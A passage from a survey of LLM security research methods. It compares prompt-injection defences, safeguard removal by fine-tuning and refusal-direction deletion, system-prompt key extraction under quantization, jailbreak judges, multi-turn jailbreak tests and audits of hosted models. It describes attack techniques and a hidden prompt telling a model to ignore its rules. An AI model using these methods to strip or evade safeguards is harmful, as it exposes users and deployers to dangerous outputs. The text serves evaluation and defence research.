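Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how closely training keeps the model to the original. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

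An earlier training recipe called SecAlign always put the hidden instruction at the end of the document. Models trained that way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In agent tasks, where the model uses tools on someone's behalf, the last instruction was often the user's own request, so the model returned nothing. Chen and colleagues moved about half of the hidden instructions to the start. With that change, Llama-3.3-70B completed 84.5% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, up from 15.5%. The researchers could identify the cause because they had trained the same checkpoint both ways.

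| Model | Test | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | AlpacaFarm, fixed attacks | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | AlpacaFarm, gradient search | 98.1% | 47.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaFarm, gradient search | 87.0% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.7% | 2.2% |

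The first two rows use the same model and the same benchmark, a set of instruction-following tasks. If Chen and colleagues had tested only fixed attacks, the defence would have looked almost perfect. Gradient search requires the attacker to have the defended weights. This assumption may be too pessimistic for a company that retrains a model and keeps the result private, but it is realistic for Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose defended weights can be downloaded.

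### Repeated runs and exact probabilities

Because sampling is random, a model may answer a question on a single try even if it refuses it fairly often. Epifantsev and colleagues therefore asked Llama each open-ended question ten times and Qwen eight times. They sorted the questions by whether Llama never, sometimes or mostly refused them, which one run per question could not have shown.

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the same backdoor in twelve copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, using four fine-tuning methods with three random seeds each, and generated text from each copy under 510 sampling settings. The 6,120 outputs show whether the memorised examples leak in general or only under particular settings.

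A researcher running a model locally can answer some questions without sampling replies. One pass through the model gives the probability of every token in a chosen reply, and multiplying them gives the probability of the whole reply. If a model would reveal a particular password once in a million tries, the researcher can calculate that probability directly, while a customer who sees only text might need a million queries to notice the leak.

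### Removing safeguards and measuring the difference

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combined several of these techniques to ask how much a model's refusals hold back. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, before and after removing the safeguards. For each version they estimated a single quantity:

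effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate

Dombrowski and colleagues removed safeguards in three ways. They fine-tuned models on harmful examples, fine-tuned them on harmless ones, and deleted the refusal direction from the weights. The compliance rate is the share of openly harmful questions that the model answers. The set of 1,111 questions is new and covers biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The safety gap is the model's capability after its safeguards are removed minus its capability before. The table gives the biology results for fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. Its capability figures are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

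| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
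| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between a model's capability before and after its safeguards are removed widens with model size. The gap does grow, though not at every step, from 0.32 to 0.65 across the Llama models and from below zero to about 0.6 across the Qwen models. Most of the original Llama models refuse nearly everything, so their gap grows because the larger models know more and comply more once the safeguards are gone. The small Qwen models, however, hardly refuse even before removal. Between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, Qwen's capability before removal fell by 0.33 while its capability after removal rose by 0.24, so more than half of the increase in its gap came from better refusals in the larger original models.

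Removing the safeguards barely changed most models' accuracy on WMDP, so they already had the knowledge it tests. How much ordinary performance dropped depended on the method. Llama-3.1-8B originally gave good answers to 93% of trivia questions, compared with 92% after deletion of its refusal direction and 70% after harmful fine-tuning. Deletion also produced the higher compliance rate, 98% on the biology questions.

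Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a thousand examples with only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals, also raised its compliance on the biology questions from 0% to 86%. A developer who adapts Llama for a harmless purpose may therefore remove most of its refusals without noticing.

The capability figure is crude. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing, guessed every time and always complied would score 0.25. The toolkit also measures knowledge and compliance on different questions, and a correct multiple-choice answer doesn't show that a model could give useful help with a weapon. For the largest Llama model, Dombrowski and colleagues had to use a separate training set-up with quantization. They tested no Mistral models and note that two families are too few to show a general trend.

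### What closed services offer instead

Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy, and the customer can then prompt it. This is enough to study some of the same questions. Zhan and others removed GPT-4's safeguards this way in a 2024 paper cited by Dombrowski and colleagues. But the provider controls the training method and can reject the data, and the customer never receives the new weights, so they can't delete a refusal direction, run Microsoft's scanner or compare activations before and after fine-tuning.

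Some services also return probabilities for the generated text, which help researchers measure the model's confidence. According to Michaelov and colleagues, none provides the full distribution over possible tokens or any internal values. Customers can often adjust settings such as the temperature, but they cannot make generation fully deterministic. A researcher who repeats a prompt and gets a different answer may not know whether the cause was chance, a new version or a changed filter.

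Researchers without suitable hardware can use the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States or a European counterpart, which give free remote access to the internal values of widely used open-weight models. Researchers then don't need a large server of their own, but they still depend on developers releasing the weights.

### What the weights leave out

Michaelov and colleagues set out which conclusions each kind of model can support:

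| Aim of the study | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something can happen | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if, in addition, the model's effect can be separated from the surrounding system's | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if, in addition, the provider releases information it now withholds | Enough |
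| Explain behaviour from internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

A working jailbreak of a commercial assistant belongs in the first row. It proves that the assistant was vulnerable on that day, and access to the weights would not strengthen that proof. The claim that a defence stops 98% of attacks is a measurement, so it needs a model that stays the same.

The table somewhat overstates how useful open-weight models are for comparisons. Michaelov and colleagues themselves warn that overlap between training and test data can distort results. Suppose Alibaba had trained a Qwen model on published jailbreak prompts and Meta had not done so with Llama. Qwen would probably do better on a test made of those prompts, even if both models were equally vulnerable to new ones. A researcher with both sets of weights would have no reliable way to tell whether Qwen had been trained on the test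 prompts.

Chen and colleagues also couldn't say why the original Llama-3.3-70B often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in loops in their logs, because Meta hasn't disclosed enough about how it trained the model after pretraining. The original completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. After they trained their defence into it, it completed 84.5%, although the training was meant only to make it ignore injections. The other models they tested on these tasks showed no such gain.

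Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B, which they had not planted. Their method ranked sensitive political topics well above chance (0.54 against 0.16), but scored only 0.30 with a different distance measure. Even a strong result would show only that the model processes these topics unusually. Alibaba might have trained it to avoid them, or it might have absorbed the pattern from censored text during pretraining, and researchers can't tell which from the weights.

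Answering questions about causes like these requires the training data, and often checkpoints saved during training. A few model families, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, come with their data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can use these models to trace a weakness to the examples that produced it, but they would still have to show that the same explanation holds for Llama, Qwen or Mistral.

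## Controlled comparisons across families, sizes and settings

A researcher who has a model's weights can change one detail of an experiment, such as the number of bits per weight, hold everything else fixed, and measure the effect. Such comparisons are the most direct evidence of how far a finding about one checkpoint holds for another. In some, the attack success rate differs by tens of percentage points between two copies of a model that most papers would call by the same name.

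### Claims that go beyond the tested models

For *Chasing Shadows*, Jonathan Evertz and fourteen colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Just over half studied the security of the models themselves. The rest used models as tools, for example to find bugs. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls and then discussed their disagreements.

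One of these pitfalls is the surrogate fallacy, drawing conclusions about untested models without evidence that the results carry over. The reviewers found it in 34 papers (47.2%). It affected the whole study in 14 of them and part of the study in 19, and the reviewers thought it likely in one. They also counted claims about untested quantization methods, and they treated loosely worded claims about language models in general as partial cases.

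Another pitfall is model ambiguity, which means leaving out details that readers need to identify a model exactly. It affected all the models in 53 papers (73.6%) and some of the models in another nine, and none of these papers acknowledged it. One missing detail, such as the quantization level, was enough for a model to count as ambiguous.

The reviewers' agreement was 0.69 for ambiguity but only 0.27 for the surrogate fallacy, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 47.2% is therefore a rough estimate of how often researchers overreach.

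### A secret key and 35 configurations

Evertz and colleagues then measured how much the missing details can matter. They put a secret key in a model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and tried to extract it with 16 types of attack, including prompt injections and jailbreaks. An attempt succeeded if the key appeared in the output. They planned 1,000 attempts per configuration, spread evenly over the attack types.

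The targets were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code. Some copies came from Ollama, a program for running models locally, and others from TheBloke, a Hugging Face account that publishes quantized models. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Bits per weight | CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | Llama 2 7B, Ollama | Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama |
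|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized | 18.21 | 19.39 | 6.14 | 11.22 | 21.18 |
| 8 | 14.29 | 63.27 | 5.73 | 6.64 | 10.04 |
| 6 | 15.69 | 61.22 | 6.64 | 7.24 | 11.35 |
| 5 | 18.61 | 62.24 | 6.04 | 25.51 | 18.37 |
| 4 | 15.49 | 58.16 | 4.02 | 29.59 | 16.87 |
| 3 | 40.95 | 70.41 | 8.05 | 17.35 | 22.59 |
| 2 | 69.52 | 67.35 | 1.61 | 13.88 | 32.33 |

Ollama's CodeLlama revealed the key in 18.21% of attempts unquantized and 69.52% at 2 bits, but the rate hardly changed between 4 and 8 bits. TheBloke's copies of the same model revealed it in around 60% of attempts even at 8 bits. The rates for the two 4-bit copies of Llama 2 7B differ by a factor of seven, so a paper that reported only "Llama 2 7B, 4-bit" would leave out details that greatly affect the result. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, which could be the quantization method, the chat template or the software that ran the model.

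Quantizing a model to fewer bits didn't always make it leak more. Ollama's Llama 2 leaked least at 2 bits, perhaps because quantization had damaged the model too badly for it to repeat a key accurately. Llama 3.1 leaked half as often at 8 bits as it did unquantized.

Some of the smaller differences are probably chance. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n independent attempts, the standard error of the difference is:

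SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

A gap should be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With n = 1,000:

| Comparison | Rates | Gap in points | SE in points | Gap ÷ SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama (Ollama), 8 and 6 bits | 14.29% and 15.69% | 1.40 | 1.60 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8 bits and unquantized | 10.04% and 21.18% | 11.14 | 1.60 | 6.9 |
| Llama 2 7B at 4 bits, Ollama and TheBloke | 4.02% and 29.59% | 25.57 | 1.57 | 16.3 |
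| CodeLlama (Ollama), unquantized and 2 bits | 18.21% and 69.52% | 51.31 | 1.90 | 27.0 |

These standard errors are too small for conclusions about attacks in general, because attempts of the same type tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of attempts per type (62.5 here) and ρ is the correlation between attempts of the same type. If ρ is only 0.1, the standard errors become 2.7 times as large. The gap for Llama 3.1 then shrinks to 2.6 standard errors, but the last two gaps in the table are still far larger than chance would explain.

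Some rates also seem to come from far fewer than 1,000 attempts. All seven figures for TheBloke's CodeLlama match whole-number counts out of 98 (57 out of 98, for example, is 58.16%), and so does the 29.59% for Llama 2. If the Llama 2 rate is based on 98 attempts, the standard error of the Llama 2 comparison rises to 4.7 points. The gap is still more than five times the standard error, but the difference between the two unquantized copies of Llama 2 would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

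Closed models also vary between versions. On the same test, one snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts and a later one in 16.11%.

### What quantization does to refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether quantized models that still write well also still refuse harmful requests. It compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families with at most about 7 billion parameters each. In ten of the combinations, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved, so a developer who checked only quality might have approved all ten.

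The quantization method affected refusal rates more than the number of bits did. When a judge model counted refusals, Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for local use, never changed a model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. Two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, changed it by up to 57 and 51 points, respectively. By a more direct measure of refusals, AWQ and GPTQ lowered the rate by 62 and 68 points for Llama 3.2 1B, 23 and 21 for Llama 3.2 3B, and 16 and 12 for Mistral 7B. Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its refusals under GPTQ.

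Kadadekar also looked for an explanation in the models' activations. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original in every copy checked. Refusals could therefore collapse while the direction that researchers use to locate them barely changed, so checking the direction is no substitute for sending harmful requests and reading the answers.

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B at 16 bits and in three quantized forms. On 300 prompts designed to elicit deception, the share of deceptive answers rose from 42.67% at 16 bits to 53.67% at 4 bits with a simple rounding method. Compliance with unsafe requests rose from 14.67% to 19.00% with the same method, but fell to 11.00% with AWQ, another 4-bit method. They gave no confidence intervals. By the formula above, the 11-point rise in deception is 2.7 standard errors, while the 4.33-point rise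 in compliance is only 1.4 and could easily be due to chance.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to change much more. Its compliance rate rose from 56.67% to 77.56% at 4 bits, but the share of incoherent, repetitive answers also rose, from 3% to 42%. When asked for an insult, the 4-bit model kept repeating variants of the word "insinuating". Some of the apparent drop in refusals may therefore have occurred because the model could no longer write coherent answers, including refusals.

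Agnihotri and colleagues also showed that an attacker can target the quantized copy alone. They used gradient search to find a suffix that would make the 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply and the 16-bit original refuse. On 426 new requests, the suffix widened the gap in harmful compliance between the two from 8 to 14 points, mostly by making the original refuse more often. The effect is modest, but it means tests of the original can miss attacks tuned to a quantized copy.

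Quantization can affect larger models from the same families less. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, applied five quantization methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B. On a set of 939 English requests that models should refuse, no method changed the attack success rate of Llama or Qwen by more than 0.7 points. The results were different for harmful requests in other languages. The table shows the percentage of responses that a judge model classed as safe.

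| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unquantized | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 78.7 | 6.9 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unquantized | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ | 87.0 | 74.5 | 72.3 |

The two unquantized models are within four points of each other in English but 66 points apart in Korean. An English-only study would have missed both the difference between the families and most of the damage from quantization. Some of the remaining responses were irrelevant or nonsensical rather than harmful, and the judge put these in a separate category.

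Earlier research on quantization is also mixed. *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every technique tested weakened safety. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared four methods on Llama and Mistral models and found that no single method was best at 4 bits. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, found the quantized models more robust in 51.59% of their adversarial tests and the originals more robust in 42.86%. Those tests measured whether models still wrote correct code after small changes to the prompt, such as swapping in synonyms or translating it into German and back, so they are weak evidence about resistance to jailbreaks.

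These results suggest that quantization can weaken refusals badly, and that the size and even the direction of the change depend on the model, method and language. Researchers therefore have to test the exact copy they want to make claims about. Customers of a hosting company can't always do that, since the host may have altered the model without telling them.

### Templates and system messages

The text around a request affects the result even when the checkpoint is fixed. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran the gradient-based attack GCG on Llama-3.1-8B in several reasonable ways. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any prompt tried during the search worked.

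| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended template, 16 bits | 77% |
| Default template in Hugging Face's software | 85% |
| Meta's template, with unusual characters allowed in the attack | 73% |
| Meta's template, 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

Leaving out the system message lowered the attack success rate by 30 points, more than any other change. A team that tested Llama without a system message would have reported a much safer model than a team that included one, as Meta recommends, and both could have described their test as "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attacked with GCG".

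Errors in the attack code can have a similar effect and are harder to notice. On Llama 2 7B, Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling a whitespace token before GCG's target answer reduced the attack's success rate by 28%. The token disappears when the software turns the output into readable text, so a researcher reading the answers would not see the error and might credit the model with better defences.

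### Judges and sampling

Successes were easy to count in the secret-key test because the key either appeared in the output or did not. Most jailbreak studies have no such marker, so they use another language model as a judge. Searching for stock refusal phrases is simpler, but the two methods can give very different results. When Agnihotri and colleagues attacked the 4-bit Qwen3-4B with their suffix, a judge model classified 46% of the answers as harmful compliance, while a search for refusal phrases put compliance at 80%. Many answers opened with "Sure" but contained little harmful content.

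Automated judges can also misjudge broken models. One quantization method made Gemma-7B produce irrelevant or invalid text, but the classifiers Al Hakim and colleagues used gave it an attack success rate of 100% on two benchmarks. The researchers noticed the fault and left that combination of model and method out of their later analysis. A study that reported only success rates could have presented it as the most dangerous model.

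*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and two Gemma models. An automated judge had already classed every answer as a successful attack, but humans agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, based on the paper's counts (its printed percentages seem to be reversed). On a subset split evenly between harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

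That result sounds worse for judges than it is. The set leaves out all the answers that the first judge had classed as safe, most of them plain refusals that any judge would recognise. It does show that the positive verdicts, which make up an attack success rate, are the ones that most need checking. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a correction:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of positive verdicts that humans confirm

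If humans confirm half of a judge's positive verdicts, a reported attack success rate of 60% becomes 30%. The confirmed share has to come from the same model and attack, because judges make different errors on different ones. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.3 million answers. The two judges' success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, even though all four models in the model comparison derived from Mistral 7B. With differences that large, the choice of judge could reverse a ranking of defences.

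False positives also accumulate when an attack makes many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful. An attack that sends 100 prompts and keeps the best answer would then appear to succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, against a model that never complied. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

A model used as a judge can also change between versions. In a separate experiment, *Chasing Shadows* found that one snapshot of GPT-4 caught 82% of hateful tweets and a later one caught 41% with the same instructions. Researchers who write only that "GPT-4" judged their results don't tell readers which snapshot they used, even though snapshots can differ this much.

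Many studies run models at a temperature of 0, which chat services seldom do, and so miss harmful answers that users would sometimes get. Testing few requests also makes the measured success rate less precise. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%, and Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used as few as 40 or 50 requests.

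Large effects remain despite these problems. Kadadekar had a second judge relabel 11,470 answers. The two judges' labels matched on 90% of them, and all ten worrying cases remained. Beyer and colleagues recommend human checks of about a hundred answers per new attack or defence, which would also catch the worst errors with little effort.

### Cisco's comparison of eight models

The concerns about judges apply directly to *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), one of the broader comparisons of model families. The researchers tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security products. They used one of those products for the tests, and they say the report is meant partly to show the value of such products.

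Each model received 1,024 single prompts from Cisco's private collection. In a second test, GPT-3.5 Turbo held conversations with the models, usually five to ten turns long, and adapted its approach to their replies. It pursued 96 harmful goals with five strategies, such as role play or gradual escalation, and then judged whether it had succeeded.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
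|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

Attacks succeeded more often in conversation than on single prompts for every model. Cisco reports a two- to tenfold increase, though the range in its own figures is 1.7 to 8.5 times. Gemma had the fourth-highest attack success rate on single prompts but the lowest in conversation, so either test alone would have been misleading about its security.

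Chang and colleagues argue that the pattern arose because Google put more work into alignment, while Meta, Mistral and Alibaba concentrated on capabilities and left safeguards to whoever deploys the model. The comparison can't establish this, because the models also differ in size. Gemma-3-1B has about a seventieth as many parameters as the Llama model. It may have resisted attacks in long conversations because of its training, or it may have been too weak to follow a complicated attack to the end.

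The two columns also do not measure the same attack with and without conversation. The single prompts came from a different collection, and an adaptive attacker gets several chances to succeed. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also an old model by late 2025, and the report does not mention any human check of the model's verdicts. The finding that persistence helps attackers is believable because the increase is large for seven of the eight models. The exact percentages, and the order of models a few points apart, are much less reliable.

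### Training effects that stay in one family

Differences between families can also affect research on training, including the training of defences. Lambert and Brand worry that results on Qwen might not reproduce elsewhere, and experiments in mathematics give this some support. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which is not a security study, Shao and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers, including random ones. Qwen models specialised in mathematics still improved substantially, but Llama models often did not improve.

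They explain that the training brought out useful habits Qwen had already acquired in pretraining. A researcher who had tested only Qwen could have concluded that the reward was teaching the model mathematics. Someone testing a defence could make the same mistake. If a training recipe makes Qwen refuse more jailbreaks, the recipe may be good, or it may be strengthening something Alibaba had already trained into the model. Repeating the training on Llama and Mistral, with an uninformative version of the recipe for comparison, would help separate these explanations.

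### Small test models and today's largest ones

Most of the controlled comparisons above use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Qwen3.8-Max, which anyone may download, has 2.4 trillion parameters, 300 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B, and uses about 12 times as many for each token. Llama 3.1 is also two years older than Qwen3.8-Max. The leading closed models are even more capable, and outsiders can't repeat these experiments on them at different precisions.

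Tests on a small model can overstate or understate how vulnerable a more capable model is. In the secret-key test, unquantized Llama 3.1 8B revealed the key in 21% of attempts, while three GPT-4o snapshots from the same year did so in 0.1% to 1.0%. An estimate for GPT-4o based on Llama would have been at least twenty times too high. In Cisco's conversations, by contrast, the smallest model was the hardest to break. A more capable model may recognise an attack that a small one misses, but it may also follow a disguised or lengthy instruction that a small one could not. When its refusals fail, it is also more useful to a criminal, as the tests of Llama models without safeguards suggested.

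Some evidence suggests that quantization does less damage to larger models. AWQ and GPTQ removed about three times as many refusals from Llama 3.2 1B as from Llama 3.2 3B, and 4-bit quantization damaged Qwen3-1.7B more than Qwen3-4B. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, Kharinaev and colleagues also found that larger models behaved more consistently across methods. If the trend continues at larger sizes, the most alarming figures come from small models, which are the least like commercial ones.

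Assuming that it does would be risky, because operators have the most reason to compress the largest models. Qwen3.8-Max needs 4,800 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone at 16 bits per weight, and 1,200 at 4 bits. The refusal tests by Kadadekar, Agnihotri and colleagues, and Al Hakim and colleagues only cover models of up to 8 billion parameters.

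## Audits of hosted models

Having another company run the same model is the smallest step from a laboratory to a live service. A researcher who can't fit Llama-3-70B on their own hardware can pay a hosting company by the token and select the model by name. In a published study, attacks on the hosted copy and on a downloaded copy would both appear as attacks on Llama-3-70B. They are equivalent only if the host loaded Meta's weights at the usual precision, applied the right template and used the requested settings. Customers see only the text the model produces, so they need statistical tests to check whether the host met these conditions.

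### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two collections of data could have come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model on their own machine, and samples several answers to each prompt from both. Because a model can answer the same prompt in many ways, the auditor then tests whether the two sets of answers differ by more than this randomness would explain.

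Their measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference copy, z and z′ are two answers from the service to the same prompt, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers within a set, and the terms cancel. The best similarity measure that Gao and colleagues tried was also one of the simplest. It counts the positions where two answers match and divides by the length of the answers, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

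Suppose an auditor sends a harmful request twice to the reference copy and twice to the service. The reference copy returns "I cannot help" and "I cannot assist", while the service returns "I will help" and "I can help". Within each pair, the answers match in two of three words, so their similarity is 2/3. Between the pairs, "I cannot help" matches each service answer in two words and "I cannot assist" matches each in one, so the average similarity is 1/2. The MMD is therefore 2/3 + 2/3 − 2 × 1/2 = 1/3.

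To judge whether 1/3 is large, the auditor pools the answers, divides them into two new groups and recomputes the figure. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways. The true grouping gives 1/3 and the other two give −1/6 (an estimate from a small sample can fall below zero). The true grouping gives the largest figure, but that would happen by chance a third of the time. Real audits need more data. Gao and colleagues used an average of ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts.

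In simulations with Llama and Mistral models, the test used samples of this size to detect quantized or watermarked copies at a median rate of 77.4%. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its own output. The test nearly always detected when one model replaced another, except within the Llama family, where it distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B only 75% of the time. This exception is a problem because a host could save money by substituting the small model for the large one.

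### The Llama audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies. Each endpoint served one model, either the 8- or 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of the model, because 16-bit is a common and accepted format. Auditing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost at most a dollar.

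Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon Bedrock's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks' four and one of Replicate's two. Every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed. The researchers' threshold was strict enough that chance alone would be expected to produce less than one failure. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together and reports that no provider saw the results before publication.

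Some differences were large. When continuing Wikipedia passages, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights in its output about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its answers also seemed less varied than the reference copy's, possibly because the service didn't apply the requested temperature, but the audit couldn't establish the cause.

These results describe services from more than two years ago, so a customer today would have to repeat the test. They also don't show that the failing endpoints were less safe, because the prompts were Wikipedia passages, programming problems and ordinary instructions, and the audit didn't measure refusals. For the same reason, a host could pass while running a filter that acts only on harmful requests, so a security researcher who wants to use a hosted model should run the comparison on the attack prompts as well.

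The auditor also needs to run a reference copy of the model. Few university groups could do this for Qwen3.8-Max or Mistral Large 4, so the models that researchers most need to rent are the hardest to audit. Researchers can still compare several hosts with one another, or one host's answers in March with its answers in June. Agreement between hosts would be reassuring, but they could all be making the same mistake.

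### An audit that is harder to recognise

A dishonest host could try to detect an audit and send only the auditor's requests to the genuine model. Ten copies of one prompt from the same customer would be a strong clue. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the service only once and choose prompts from real conversations to avoid detection. They presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

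For each prompt, the auditor collects one answer from the service and 100 from a local copy. The local model then scores all 101. At each position in an answer, it sorts its vocabulary from the likeliest token to the least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' places in that order. An answer made entirely of first choices scores 0. The service's answer then receives a rank:

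r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with an equal score) ÷ 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 73 local answers score lower and none ties, r is 0.73. When the service runs the same model, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 100 prompts should give roughly ten ranks in each tenth of the range. A host whose copy often picks tokens to which the original assigns low probability would produce too many ranks near 1, while a host that sets the temperature too low would produce too many near 0.

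Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that answered only some requests with an altered copy of the model. The table gives the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over all shares of requests answered by the altered copy, from 0% to 100%.

| Altered copy | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2-3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
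| Mistral-7B v0.3 at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.895 | 0.802 |

Both tests easily detect a hidden system prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules, but neither reliably detects 8-bit quantization. In the secret-key experiment, Llama 3.1 8B leaked its key half as often at 8 bits as it did unquantized, so a hosted 8-bit copy could pass an audit of this size and still give a different attack success rate from the original.

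On live services, the rank-based test flagged Llama-3.2-3B at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, in more than 95% of trials. It did not flag Gemma-2-9B at Nebius or Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's own service. The MMD test flagged the Mistral endpoint in every trial, apparently because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials. After a failed audit, auditors should therefore examine the answers before accusing the host of swapping models.

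Zhu and colleagues haven't tested whether a host could still recognise their audit. Their method also needs the genuine weights, so it can't check a closed model.

### Resold access to closed models

Researchers who test closed models can have a worse version of this problem. Some buy access from resellers that operate without the developer's approval, often because the developer doesn't sell in their country. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs and identifies 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers. In a sample from two 2024 conferences, 21 of 92 projects that used language models through an API relied on at least one shadow API.

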